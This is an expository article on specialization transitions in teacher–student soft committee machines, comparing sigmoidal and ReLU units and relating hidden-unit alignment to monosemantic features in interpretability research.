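# Specialization transitions in teacher–student committee machines and monosemantic units

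## Hidden units, features and the teacher–student setup

An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. A hidden unit, which sits between the input and the output, adds up the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks look for units that respond to features, which are recognisable properties of the input such as a colour or a curved edge. Some hidden units respond to a single feature, but many respond to several unrelated ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) ask why units only sometimes line up with single features, and why units that do are common in some networks but very rare in large language models.

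Nobody can calculate the answer for a large network, but in the 1990s physicists solved a much smaller model, the committee machine, in which something similar happens. In this model, a two-layer "student" network learns from examples labelled by a two-layer "teacher" network. With little data, all the student's hidden units carry the same mixture of the teacher's units. Past a certain amount of data, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. Physicists call this change specialization, and for several versions of the model they can compute how much data it requires.

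### One feature or several

A monosemantic unit responds to one feature. In their survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a unit in a language model that is strongly active at the word "blue" and nearly inactive elsewhere. They also want a causal check, in which raising or lowering the unit's activity should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

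A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. For example, a unit in an image classifier might be strongly active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars, so its activity alone is not enough to tell which of the two is in the picture. The mixtures in real networks can be much larger. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) pairs a language model whose units are sparsely active with a dense model that has about an eighth as many units, and traces which units of the sparse model feed into each unit of the dense one. A typical unit of the dense model draws 80% of its content from roughly 150 units of the sparse model.

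The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units, or more generally dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, but Elhage and colleagues argue that this does little harm when features are rarely active. In one of their examples, a network stores five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon.

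If a layer represents more features than it has units, some of its units have to be polysemantic. But a layer with exactly as many units as features may also have polysemantic units, because it can represent each feature by a pattern spread over several units. The standard committee machine isolates this second case. It has as many units as things to represent, so its mixed units are not caused by a shortage of units.

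Asking whether single units represent features makes sense only if something distinguishes those units from arbitrary combinations of them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. An activation function applied to each unit separately normally provides one, although how strongly it does so depends on the function's shape.

### The teacher, the student and the committee machine

In the teacher–student setup, a fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns from those labels. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, review the setup's history in statistical physics, where physicists used it mainly to calculate how well a trained network does on inputs outside its training data. It is useful here because the correct answer, including the teacher's weights, is known in advance.

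The student has N inputs and K hidden units. Its output for an input x is

y(x) = (1/√K) · [ g(h_1) + g(h_2) + … + g(h_K) ],  with h_i = w_i · x / √N.

Here w_i is the vector of N adjustable weights of unit i, h_i is the unit's potential, and g is the activation function. The teacher has the same form, with M units, fixed weight vectors v_1 to v_M, and potentials u_1 to u_M. All weight vectors have length √N, which, with the factor 1/√N, keeps the potentials of order one for any N. In the simplest version, the teacher's vectors are perpendicular to each other and M equals K, so the student can match the teacher exactly.

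The name "committee machine" comes from an older form of the model, the hard committee machine, whose hidden units output only plus or minus one. *Phase transitions of neural networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes its output as a majority vote among K members and notes that training uses only the majority's decision, never a single member's vote. Likewise, the soft committee machine, which has smooth or ReLU units (ReLU outputs zero for negative potentials and the potential itself for positive ones), is trained only on the sum of its units' outputs. The training data don't include the outputs of individual teacher units, so if a student unit becomes aligned with one teacher unit, it does so because this helps the student's total output match the teacher's.

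The student trains on P examples by reducing the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The generalization error ε_g, half the expected squared difference on a new input, measures how well the student has learned. Since the student has NK adjustable weights, the natural measure of the amount of data is α = P/(NK), the number of examples per weight.

### Overlaps

The overlap of two weight vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, describe a student by only three of them:

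- R, the overlap of a student unit with its matched teacher unit;
- S, its overlap with any other teacher unit;
- C, the overlap between two student units.

The degree of specialization is Δ = R − S. A student with five hidden units has 25 overlaps with the teacher and 10 among its own units. Three numbers can replace these 35 only if all hidden units behave alike, which Biehl and colleagues assume and then check by simulating small networks. Physicists call such quantities order parameters because a few of them describe the state of a system with a huge number of parts.

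For K = 2, the student–teacher overlaps form a 2×2 table. The values below are invented for illustration, with C = 0.1 in both states.

| | Mixed: teacher unit 1 | Mixed: teacher unit 2 | Specialized: teacher unit 1 | Specialized: teacher unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Student unit 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the mixed state, R = S = 0.5 and Δ = 0, and both student units play the same role. In the specialized state, Δ = 0.8, and each student unit corresponds to a different teacher unit.

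Exchanging student units 1 and 2 swaps the rows of the table but leaves the output unchanged, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This permutation symmetry gives a student with K units K! equivalent arrangements, 6 for three units and about 3.6 million for ten. All of them fit the labels equally well, so the starting weights and the noise in training determine which student unit matches which teacher unit. The mixed state keeps the symmetry, while a specialized state breaks it, much as a cooling magnet settles on one direction although none is favoured. Measuring alignment therefore requires finding the matching first. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) defines its alignment measure as the best value over all possible pairings of student and teacher units.

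### Why a few overlaps determine the error

Suppose the N components of the input are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each potential is then a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the student and teacher potentials are jointly Gaussian when N is large. Their means are zero, so their variances and covariances determine the distribution. These variances and covariances are the overlaps. For example, the average of h_i times u_m equals the overlap of w_i with v_m. Because the error depends on the input only through the potentials, its average over inputs depends on the NK individual weights only through the overlaps.

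For the sigmoidal activation erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, Biehl and colleagues carry out the average exactly:

ε_g = 1/3 + ((K − 1)/π) · [ arcsin(C/2) − 2 arcsin(S/2) ] − (2/π) · arcsin(R/2).

A student with random weights has R = S = C = 0 and an error of 1/3. The values in the table give an error of 0.0275 for the mixed state and 0.0203 for the specialized state. The mixed student's error is already more than 90% below the initial error, even though its hidden units do not distinguish between the teacher's units, and specialization reduces it only slightly further.

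### Training at a temperature

Physicists assume that the student's weights move to reduce the training error while random noise perturbs them. They study the probability of each setting of the weights after a very long time rather than following a particular training run. This probability is proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the total error on the P training examples. The inverse temperature β controls how strictly training minimizes the error, and a large β means little noise.

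Two things compete in this state of equilibrium. Low error makes a setting of the weights more probable. But a table of overlaps describes many settings at once, and a table that a larger volume of settings satisfies has an advantage whatever its error. The logarithm of that volume is the entropy. Biehl and colleagues work in the limit of high temperature, where β goes to zero while the number of examples grows to compensate, so that the relevant amount of data is α̃ = βP/(NK). The student then settles where

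α̃ K ε_g − s

is smallest, with s the entropy per input dimension. Physicists call this quantity the free energy.

The two states in the table show the trade-off between entropy and error. The entropy formula of Biehl and colleagues gives s = −1.20 for the mixed state and −1.82 for the specialized one. This difference of 0.62 is per input dimension, so with N = 1,000 the mixed state occupies about e^620 times as much of the weight space. The specialized state's error is lower by 0.0073, and with K = 2 this outweighs the entropy difference only when α̃ exceeds about 43. The full calculation gives a different threshold because it lets R, S and C take their best values at each α̃ instead of using two hand-picked states, but the reason for a threshold is the same. Far more weight settings produce a mixed state than a specialized one, so the student needs a lot of data before it specializes.

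In the high-temperature limit, training error and generalization error coincide, so overfitting cannot occur. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, ran simulations at a moderate temperature with N = 50 and K = 4 and found the same qualitative behaviour. The equilibrium analysis also describes only where training ends if it runs long enough, and a real training run may stop far from that state.

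### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

The student settles at a minimum of the free energy as a function of Δ. With little data, the only minimum is at Δ = 0. In a continuous transition, which physicists call second-order, this minimum becomes a local maximum at a critical amount of data, and new minima appear right next to it. Δ then grows from zero, typically as the square root of the distance from the critical point, and the learning curve has a kink but no jump.

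In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, a separate valley appears at a finite value of Δ while the old one is still there. With more data the new valley becomes the deeper of the two, and the equilibrium value of Δ jumps. The old state survives for a while as a local optimum, and a student that started there can stay there although a better state exists. Kinzel works through an example, again at high temperature, with a single unit whose weights can only be plus or minus one. Perfect agreement with the teacher becomes the best state at α̃ ≈ 1.69, but the poor state remains a local optimum up to about 2.08, so between these values what a student has learned depends on where it started.

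The distinction matters in practice for monosemantic units. After a continuous transition, hidden units specialize gradually as the amount of data increases, but after a discontinuous one, a network may remain unspecialized even when it has enough data for specialized units.

### The shape of the activation function

Whether specialization pays at all depends on the activation function, and the Hermite expansion makes this precise. It writes the function as a sum of polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated with each other when the potential is a standard Gaussian number z:

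g(z) = μ_0 + μ_1 z + (μ_2/2)(z² − 1) + (μ_3/6)(z³ − 3z) + …

The Hermite coefficient μ_ℓ is the average of g(z) times the polynomial of order ℓ. It measures how much of a constant, linear, quadratic or cubic part the function has. For the two activation functions that recur most often, the averages come to:

| Activation | μ_1 (linear) | μ_2 (quadratic) | μ_3 (cubic) | μ_4 (quartic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
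| Sigmoidal, erf(x/√2) | 0.564 | 0 | −0.282 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 |

Zhou and colleagues split the error exactly into one term for each order. The term of order ℓ depends on the overlaps only through sums of their ℓ-th powers. For the linear term, this is the sum of the student–teacher overlaps, which is 2 in both states of the table above, so the term contributes the same error for mixed and specialized students. The sum of cubes is 0.5 in the mixed state and 1.46 in the specialized one, and the cubic term accounts for about 0.0064 of the 0.0073 difference in error for the sigmoidal student. The difference is small because a sigmoidal unit is mostly linear.

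The quadratic part of the activation does not force a student to specialize, however much data the student has. Take two units whose activation is the square of the potential, and let the student's weight vectors be (v_1 + v_2)/√2 and (v_1 − v_2)/√2. The squares of the two student potentials add up to u_1² + u_2², which is the teacher's output, so the student makes no error even though each of its units is an even mixture of both teacher units. With three or more units, the same is true when the activation also has a linear part, because one can rotate the weight vectors among themselves without changing their sum. When the teacher's weights are generic, only the cubic and higher parts tie individual student units to individual teacher units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*,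 make the corresponding distinction for very wide networks, between a student that matches nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights and one that aligns with the weights themselves.

### From teacher units to features

In the proposed correspondence, a teacher unit stands for a feature, a specialized student unit for a monosemantic unit, and an unspecialized student unit for a polysemantic one. No published work appears to offer the classic committee machine as a theory of monosemantic units, so the correspondence needs to be tested case by case.

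Interpretability researchers already talk about features in a way that gives some support to treating them as a teacher's hidden units. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions of a feature and work with the one that makes it a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. A feature is then a unit of another, ideal network, which plays the role of the teacher. *Sparse Transformer* goes further in practice by treating the units of its larger model as the features and looking for them in the smaller one. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) builds tasks whose useful features are known beforehand, as physicists do with a teacher, so that it can measure how monosemantic a unit is.

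The proposal relies on several restrictive assumptions. The features must be known and must themselves be units, which excludes any feature with no natural counterpart in a single unit, such as one that takes several units to compute. The inputs are dense and Gaussian, so every teacher unit receives some signal on every input. Features in language are mostly absent from any given input, and how rare they are strongly affects selectivity in the superposition models of Elhage and colleagues. The student has as many units as the teacher, whereas the usual account of polysemantic units starts from a network with too few. The output weights are fixed and equal, and the student returns a single number. Barez and colleagues require that changing a polysemantic unit alter the behaviour tied to each of its features, but a network with one output has no separate behaviours to alter. Some of these restrictions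 can be dropped, and models without matched widths have been solved, but the dense Gaussian inputs are the hardest to give up because the reduction to overlaps depends on them.

R, S and Δ describe the alignment of weights, while monosemanticity is about which inputs a unit is active on. With independent Gaussian inputs and perpendicular teacher vectors, the two are closely linked, because the overlap is the correlation between the student unit's potential and the teacher unit's. The square of the overlap is the share of the variation in the student unit's potential that comes from that teacher unit. The specialized unit in the table gets 81% of the variation in its potential from one teacher unit, 1% from the other, and the remaining 18% from directions unrelated to the teacher.

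Even here, Δ > 0 does not make a unit monosemantic. With K = 10, R = 0.3 and S = 0.1, the student is specialized by the physicists' definition, yet the matched teacher unit accounts for only 9% of the variation in each student unit, and the other nine together account for another 9%. The link between specialization and monosemanticity weakens further when the inputs have more structure. The study that comes closest to joining the two subjects is *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, in which Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) score alignment and selectivity separately on clustered data and find that a unit can have one without the other.

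## Sigmoidal units trained to equilibrium

The smallest committee machine that can specialize has two student units and two teacher units. Biehl and colleagues solved this case and larger machines in the high-temperature limit, using the sigmoidal activation erf(x/√2). The two-unit calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

### Two units

For K = M = 2, the student settles at the overlaps that minimize the free energy per input dimension,

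F = (βP/N) · ε_g − s,

with

ε_g = 1/3 + (1/π) · arcsin(C/2) − (2/π) · [ arcsin(R/2) + arcsin(S/2) ],

s = ½ ln{ [1 + C − (R + S)²] · [1 − C − (R − S)²] }.

The factor βP/N equals 2α̃, because there are two student weights per input dimension.

The term in C raises the error when the two student units are alike, because their outputs then vary together and their sum varies more than the teacher's output. The terms in R and S lower the error. For small x, arcsin(x/2) is approximately x/2 + x³/48. The linear part depends only on the sum R + S, so the advantage of specializing again comes entirely from the small cubic part.

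The entropy is easiest to interpret after replacing the two student vectors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The sum has squared length N(1 + C), and its overlap with the corresponding sum of teacher vectors is R + S. The first bracket is therefore the part of its squared length that lies outside the plane of the two teacher vectors. The second bracket is the same quantity for the difference. There are N − 2 dimensions outside that plane, so a longer outside part allows many more weight settings with the same overlaps. Every gain in alignment shrinks one of the brackets, and s goes to minus infinity as the student approaches a perfect copy of the teacher.

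Now take the mixed state, R = S = r. Minimizing F over r gives

βP/N = π r √(4 − r²) / (1 + C − 4r²).

Near the threshold C is almost zero, so with more data the denominator has to shrink, which pushes r towards 1/2. When r = 1/2 and C = 0, each student vector is half the sum of the teacher vectors plus a part outside the teacher's plane. These outside parts are equal and opposite for the two units, so the student's vectors add up to exactly v_1 + v_2. This makes the linear part of the student's output correct, although each unit resembles both teacher units equally.

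To see whether this state is stable, raise R by Δ/2 and lower S by Δ/2. The free energy changes by

½ · [ 1/(1 − C) − (βP/N) · r / (π (4 − r²)^(3/2)) ] · Δ².

The first term in the bracket is the entropy that the student loses by specializing, and the second is the resulting reduction in error, weighted by the amount of data. With little data, the bracket is positive and any small Δ decays. The bracket reaches zero at βP/N ≈ 47.4, where r ≈ 0.483 and C ≈ −0.003. This corresponds to α̃ ≈ 23.7, the critical value that Biehl and colleagues found by minimizing the free energy numerically. The reduction in error is proportional to r, so, to this order, starting to specialize doesn't reduce the error until the student has learned the mixture and its units overlap with the teacher's.

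Minimizing the same formulas below, at and above the threshold gives the following states.

| α̃ | R | S | Error ε_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.028 |
| 23.7 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.013 |

Above the threshold, Δ grows as a square root, so it rises quickly at first and reaches 0.3 at α̃ ≈ 25.7, only 8% more data than the critical amount. At α̃ = 40, the matched teacher unit accounts for 68% of the variation in a student unit's potential, and the other teacher unit for about 2.5%. If teacher units stand for features (a reading that Biehl and colleagues do not propose), then the units of a student with two sigmoidal units change smoothly from polysemantic to monosemantic as the amount of data increases.

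Biehl and colleagues checked this with Monte Carlo simulations, which change the weights at random and accept or reject each change according to its effect on the training error. They used N = 50 and β = 0.8, let the system equilibrate for 50,000 steps, and recorded the overlaps over another 50,000. The student was unspecialized at α̃ = 15 and specialized at α̃ = 40, as the theory predicts. These values of α̃ correspond to 1,875 and 5,000 examples for 100 weights. The check is coarse because two random vectors already have overlaps of around ±0.14 at N = 50, and two values of α̃ on either side of the threshold cannot locate it. Biehl and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement.

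### Three or more units

With three or more sigmoidal units, the transition is discontinuous because the machine lacks a symmetry that the two-unit machine has. When K = 2, exchanging R and S only relabels the student's units, so the free energy is the same for Δ and −Δ. When K = 3, relabelling can't turn a student with R > S into one with R < S, because each student unit overlaps most with one teacher unit in the first case, but least with one teacher unit and equally with the other two in the second.

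Expanding the error in Δ, with the average overlap r held fixed, gives a term in Δ³ with a factor (K − 1)(K − 2). This term vanishes for K = 2 and lowers the error for positive Δ when K ≥ 3. The entropy contains only even powers of Δ, so it cannot cancel the cubic term. Close to the point where the mixed state would become unstable, the Δ² term is nearly zero but the cubic term is not, so a second minimum already exists at a finite positive Δ. This argument holds for every K ≥ 3. The abstract of Oostwal and colleagues gives K > 3 for the discontinuous transition, but their results section and conclusion give K ≥ 3, in agreement with Biehl and colleagues, so the abstract evidently contains a slip. For ReLU units, however, *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2026) finds a continuous transition.

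The specialized state appears as a local minimum at α̃_s and becomes the global minimum at α̃_c, and the mixed state stops being a minimum at α̃_d. For two units, these three values of α̃ coincide.

| K | α̃_s | α̃_c | α̃_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Very large | 60.99 | 69.09 | 4πK |

With five units and α̃ = 55, the specialized state has a much lower error than the mixed state, but a mixed student can reach it only through states with a higher free energy. This barrier grows in proportion to N, so the time random noise needs to carry the student across it grows exponentially with N. The mixed state is therefore metastable.

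The value 4πK for α̃_d follows from the same stability argument as before. The error saved by a small Δ is proportional to the mixed overlap r, and with K units r is only about 1/K. A larger machine has a weaker incentive to take the first small step towards specialization, and the amount of data at which that step pays for its loss of entropy grows accordingly. Biehl and colleagues derive 4πK for large K and report that it is already very accurate for four or five units. (It gives 25.1 for two units, against the exact 23.7.)

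Biehl and colleagues wrote that the local minimum with no specialization disappears at α̃_d, which suggests that all students eventually specialize. More than twenty years later, Oostwal and colleagues found that this was incomplete, because the minimum turns into another one with R < S that persists for any larger amount of data. Its negative specialization grows in proportion to α̃ − α̃_d. In a five-unit machine, each student unit then overlaps equally with four teacher units and less with the fifth, which is perhaps the clearest case of a polysemantic unit in this model.

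The evidence that good and bad states coexist in actual networks again comes from small simulations. In runs with four hidden units, Oostwal and colleagues started students with a slight bias towards one state or the other. Below the transition, the bias made no difference and every student became unspecialized. Above it, students stayed in different long-lived states depending on how they had started, with clearly different errors. The initial bias was necessary because students would have taken far too long to find every minimum unaided.

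R, S and C describe only students whose units all behave alike, so the theory could miss other states. Oostwal and colleagues found that each minimum is stable against small changes of the individual overlaps, but they expect large networks to have partly specialized states, which R, S and C cannot represent.

### Many units

When K is large but still much smaller than N, learning happens on two separate scales. The first needs a number of examples of order N/β. On this scale the student's sum of weight vectors approaches the teacher's, with

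R = S = (1/K) · (βP/N) / (βP/N + π).

No specialized state exists yet. The error falls from 1/3 and levels off near 1/3 − 1/π ≈ 0.015. The term 1/π is the square of the linear Hermite coefficient, 0.564, so the student has learned the linear part of the teacher completely and nothing else. Learning this part removes more than 95% of the initial error.

Specialization happens on the second scale, with a number of examples of order NK/β. Each student unit then has an overlap Δ with its own teacher unit, and the remaining overlaps are of order 1/K. Measured from the mixed state, the free energy per student weight reduces to

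−½ ln(1 − Δ²) − (2α̃/π) · [ arcsin(Δ/2) − Δ/2 ].

The first term is the loss of entropy and the second is the reduction in error. For small Δ the loss is Δ²/2 and the reduction is α̃Δ³/(24π). Whatever the value of α̃, the loss is larger when Δ is close enough to zero, so on this scale no amount of data makes the mixed state unstable. For larger Δ the reduction can exceed the loss. A second minimum appears at α̃ ≈ 61 with Δ ≈ 0.6, and at α̃ ≈ 69 it becomes the deeper one, with Δ ≈ 0.76. The equilibrium student then jumps to this minimum, and its error drops from 0.015 to about 0.009. After that the error falls towards zero in inverse proportion to α̃.

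The mixed units of a large machine respond weakly to all the teacher's features, unlike the units in the interpretability literature that respond strongly to several features, such as cats and cars. With R = S = 1/K, all K teacher units together account for only 1/K of the variance in a student unit's potential, which is 10% for ten units. The rest comes from directions unrelated to the teacher that cancel in the sum over units, so only the whole layer carries usable information.

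### Lower temperatures

All of this holds in the high-temperature limit. Real training aims at a small training error, and then the particular examples in the training set matter. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, used the replica method to remove the restriction for very large K. The free energy has to be averaged over all possible training sets, which is difficult because it contains the logarithm of a sum over all weight settings. The method replaces this logarithm with the n-th power of the sum, which describes n copies of the student trained on the same examples. One computes the average for whole numbers n and then lets n go to zero. The procedure is not rigorous, and it needs an assumption about how the copies relate to each other. The simplest is replica symmetry, which assumes that every pair of copies is related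 in the same way.

The copies introduce a new quantity, δ, which is the overlap between a student unit and its counterpart in another copy, minus the overlap with the other units of that copy. δ is zero if two students trained on the same data have unrelated units, and one if their units are identical.

The transition remains discontinuous at every temperature. Since β and the amount of data now vary separately, α replaces α̃ as the measure of data. The mixed state still has an error of 1/3 − 1/π for all α and β, and it remains locally stable at every α. In the limit β → ∞, training can reach zero error. The best state then changes at α = 1, when there are exactly as many examples as weights, from the mixed state to a perfect copy of the teacher, though the mixed state persists.

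Ahr and colleagues also found a further transition within the mixed state, which the high-temperature theory misses. At this transition, δ jumps from zero to a positive value while Δ stays at zero. It occurs at α ≈ 6.18 for β = 100, at 139 for β = 10 and at 489 for β = 5. Beyond it, the individual units of separate students begin to match, and with unlimited data the students converge on the same set of weights, although no unit aligns with one teacher unit more than another. The generalization error does not change, while the training error rises slightly. So units that recur from one training run to the next need not be monosemantic. The location of this transition is less certain than the rest, because for threshold units a more careful treatment of the copies lowered the critical value and made the transition continuous.

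### Gradient descent on a fixed data set

Practitioners do not train networks to thermal equilibrium, so Ahr and colleagues compared their theory with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They argue that the two should be related because equilibrium assigns the same probability to all weight settings with the same training error. Any training method that also treats such settings alike should produce the same generalization error at a given training error, however its temperature is defined. The relation between the two errors can then be tested without knowing which learning rate corresponds to which β.

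Ahr and colleagues trained students with N = 150 and K = 10 at α = 5, or 7,500 examples for 1,500 weights. Each step drew one example at random from this fixed set, moved the weights down the gradient and restored the weight vectors to their original lengths. The learning rates ranged from 0.1 to 4. During training, the errors stayed almost constant for long stretches, much like the plateaus that occur when every example is new, and they recorded the training and generalization errors on each stretch. For small learning rates, these pairs of errors lay close to the predicted curves for the mixed and the specialized state. A few points fell in between, probably because the network was small. From a learning rate of about 2, the generalization error could be well above the prediction, and it rose sharply near a learning rate of 5.

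The student–student overlaps support the same reading. For small learning rates C shrank as 1/K², as the theory predicts, but for large ones it was sizeable and independent of K. Among students with equal training error, large learning rates apparently favour those with strongly correlated units, which violates the assumption behind the comparison. The agreement at small rates is good evidence that the mixed and specialized states exist in ordinary training. It does not test the threshold, because Ahr and colleagues could not relate the learning rate to β and so could not predict how much data gradient descent needs before its units specialize.

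### Weights of free length

The calculations so far fix the length of every student vector at the teacher's value, which would not be known in practice. In *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser dropped this constraint at high temperature. The student vectors then grow without limit, because entropy keeps increasing with their length while the error of a sigmoidal network stays bounded. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, prevents this.

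With a small penalty, the machine has states with very long vectors and states with vectors of about the teacher's length. For three or more units, both kinds have a mixed and a specialized version with a discontinuous transition between them. In the limit of many units and for one weak penalty, a mixed state with short vectors is best from α̃ ≈ 22 to α̃ ≈ 88, above which the specialized one is best. The mixed state again remains a local minimum. With fixed lengths the thresholds are different (the specialized state becomes best at 69 instead of 88), but the two states still compete.

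Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, combined free lengths and weight decay with the replica method to treat training at low temperature. For sigmoidal units, they too found a discontinuous transition at every β they considered. They tested this prediction with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, on networks with K = 10 and N = 500. Runs that started near the teacher's weights followed the specialized state. Runs that started from random weights stayed unspecialized well past the predicted transition, even though the specialized state was by then better.

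At very low temperature, the mixed state gives way to a "memorization" state. The individual units of students trained on the same data align with each other, so δ is positive, but they do not align with the teacher's units. This state resembles the additional mixed phase in the earlier replica calculation, except that here it is the best state over a whole range of α. Students in this state predict poorly on new inputs. Gradient descent from random weights also reached this state, with the error the theory predicts for it.

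Gradient descent left the memorization state and found the specialized one only at about α = 2.5. The Bayes-optimal error, the error of an ideal learner that averages over all teachers consistent with the data, is zero from α = 1 onwards. Between α = 1 and about 2.5, the examples therefore determine the teacher's units completely, but ordinary training does not find them. If the same happens with real features, polysemantic units in a trained network do not prove that the data were insufficient for monosemantic ones. The value 2.5 comes from one data set at one network size, so its exact value means little. Some of the Langevin runs also had not reached equilibrium. At small α, those that started near the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal error, which is impossible for an equilibrated student. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the favourable start.

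Weight decay affects which state the student reaches at equilibrium. When there is too little data for the student to specialize, strong weight decay is best because it keeps the student in the mixed state, where it predicts better than in the memorization state. Once there is enough data to specialize, the best weight decay drops abruptly to a much smaller value, which must be weak enough to let the student's units align with the teacher's but strong enough to prevent memorization. No single value achieves the lowest possible error at every α.

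## ReLU units: a continuous transition

In a large sigmoidal machine, the mixed state remains a local optimum no matter how much data the student has. Replacing the sigmoidal activation with ReLU removes this local optimum. Oostwal and colleagues solved both machines in the same high-temperature limit. The entropy does not depend on the activation function, so the difference between the machines comes entirely from the error.

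### The threshold

With many ReLU units, the error drops almost at once from 0.341, the value for random weights, to a plateau at 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. On this plateau R = S = 1/K, and the student has learned only the linear part of the teacher, as in the sigmoidal case. The plateau is about six times as high as the sigmoidal one because a ReLU unit also has a large quadratic part, which the student has not learned.

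Specialization again needs a number of examples of order NK/β. A student unit then has an overlap of about Δ with its own teacher unit and (1 − Δ)/K with each of the others, which keeps the linear part correct. The error becomes

ε_g = 1/4 − (1/(2π)) · [ √(1 − Δ²) + Δ · arcsin Δ ].

For small Δ, the free energy per student weight, measured from the mixed state, is

½ · [1 − α̃/(2π)] · Δ² + [1/4 − α̃/(48π)] · Δ⁴.

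For sigmoidal units, the reduction in error started only at order Δ³. For ReLU units, both the reduction in error and the loss of entropy start at order Δ², and the amount of data determines which is larger. At α̃ = 2π ≈ 6.28, the combined Δ² term changes sign and the mixed state becomes unstable. The Δ⁴ term is still positive there, so Δ grows continuously from zero and no separate minimum forms.

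Setting the derivative of the full free energy to zero gives α̃ = 2πΔ / [(1 − Δ²) · arcsin Δ], which yields the following values.

| α̃ | Δ | Share of a student unit's potential due to its own teacher unit | Error ε_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.28 | 0 | 0% | 0.091 |
| 8.0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.071 |
| 11.3 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.049 |
| 20.8 | 0.87 | 75% | 0.026 |

If we treat teacher units as features, which Oostwal and colleagues do not propose, a ReLU unit becomes monosemantic gradually. Specialization in the physicists' sense begins at α̃ = 6.28, but a single feature accounts for most of the unit's potential only when the student has nearly twice as much data.

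The threshold hardly depends on the number of hidden units, at about 6.1 for two units and 6.2 for ten. Oostwal and colleagues warn against comparing these values with the sigmoidal threshold of 69. Multiplying the activation function by a constant rescales α̃, so only the type of transition can be compared.

The transition is exactly continuous only for K = 2 and in the limit K → ∞, although they describe it as continuous for every K. At intermediate K, the expansion that produces a Δ³ term for sigmoidal units also produces one for ReLU units, proportional to the mixed overlap r ≈ 1/K. This term makes Δ jump, but only by about 0.03 for ten units, which is too little to see in a plotted learning curve or a small simulation.

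### The reversed state

Above the threshold the free energy has two minima, the specialized state with R > S and a state with R < S, which I'll call the reversed state. Sigmoidal machines also have a state with R < S, but it predicts poorly. In ReLU machines the reversed state predicts almost as well as the specialized one, and the two errors become equal as K → ∞. This follows from the large-K formulas above, in which neither the error nor the entropy changes when Δ changes sign.

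It may seem odd that a student unit pointing away from a teacher unit can help to imitate it. The explanation is the identity

max(0, x) = max(0, −x) + x.

A student unit with R = −1 outputs max(0, −x), where x is the teacher unit's potential. The teacher unit outputs max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x), and the other K − 1 student units supply the remaining x. If each has a small overlap S with the teacher unit, its average output shifts by Sx/2, so the shifts add up to x when S = 2/(K − 1). Every student unit is therefore a reversed copy of one teacher unit and also supplies a small part of the linear term for each of the others. This doesn't work for sigmoidal units, because they have no exactly linear piece.

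Oostwal and colleagues give this argument for large K. A geometric version works for any K. Take the student vectors

w_i = (2/K) · (v_1 + … + v_K) − v_i.

The student's vectors have the right length, are perpendicular to each other, and have the same sum as the teacher's vectors. They also span the same space, which is all that matters for the quadratic part. The student therefore reproduces the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher exactly, and its only errors come from the small quartic and higher parts of the ReLU function. With plenty of data, the reversed minimum lies very close to this arrangement.

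| K | R | S | Share of potential due to the matched teacher unit | Share due to all the others | Error ε_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 75% | 0.0095 |
| 10 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 64% | 36% | 0.0077 |
| 100 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 96% | 4% | 0.0014 |

Whether such a unit counts as tied to one feature depends first on K. At K = 4, every teacher unit contributes equally to every student unit, so the student units are as polysemantic as possible, even though the student predicts well. At K = 100, one teacher unit accounts for nearly all of the variation in a student unit's potential.

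Even then, the student unit is active exactly when its teacher unit is silent. The correlation between their outputs is −0.47, compared with 1 for a specialized unit. The inputs that activate the student unit share a single clear meaning, but it is the opposite of the feature. When the feature is present, the other K − 1 units carry the information about its strength. I would call the unit monosemantic, but it is not the only unit involved in representing the feature. Under the causal check that Barez and colleagues want, switching the unit off would change the output only on inputs without the feature.

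The reversed state looks more natural with Gaussian inputs than it would elsewhere, because x and −x are equally common. Real features are absent from most inputs, so a reversed unit would be active nearly all the time. Still, gradient descent also produces sign-flipped matches in much wider networks, so the state is not limited to the equilibrium theory.

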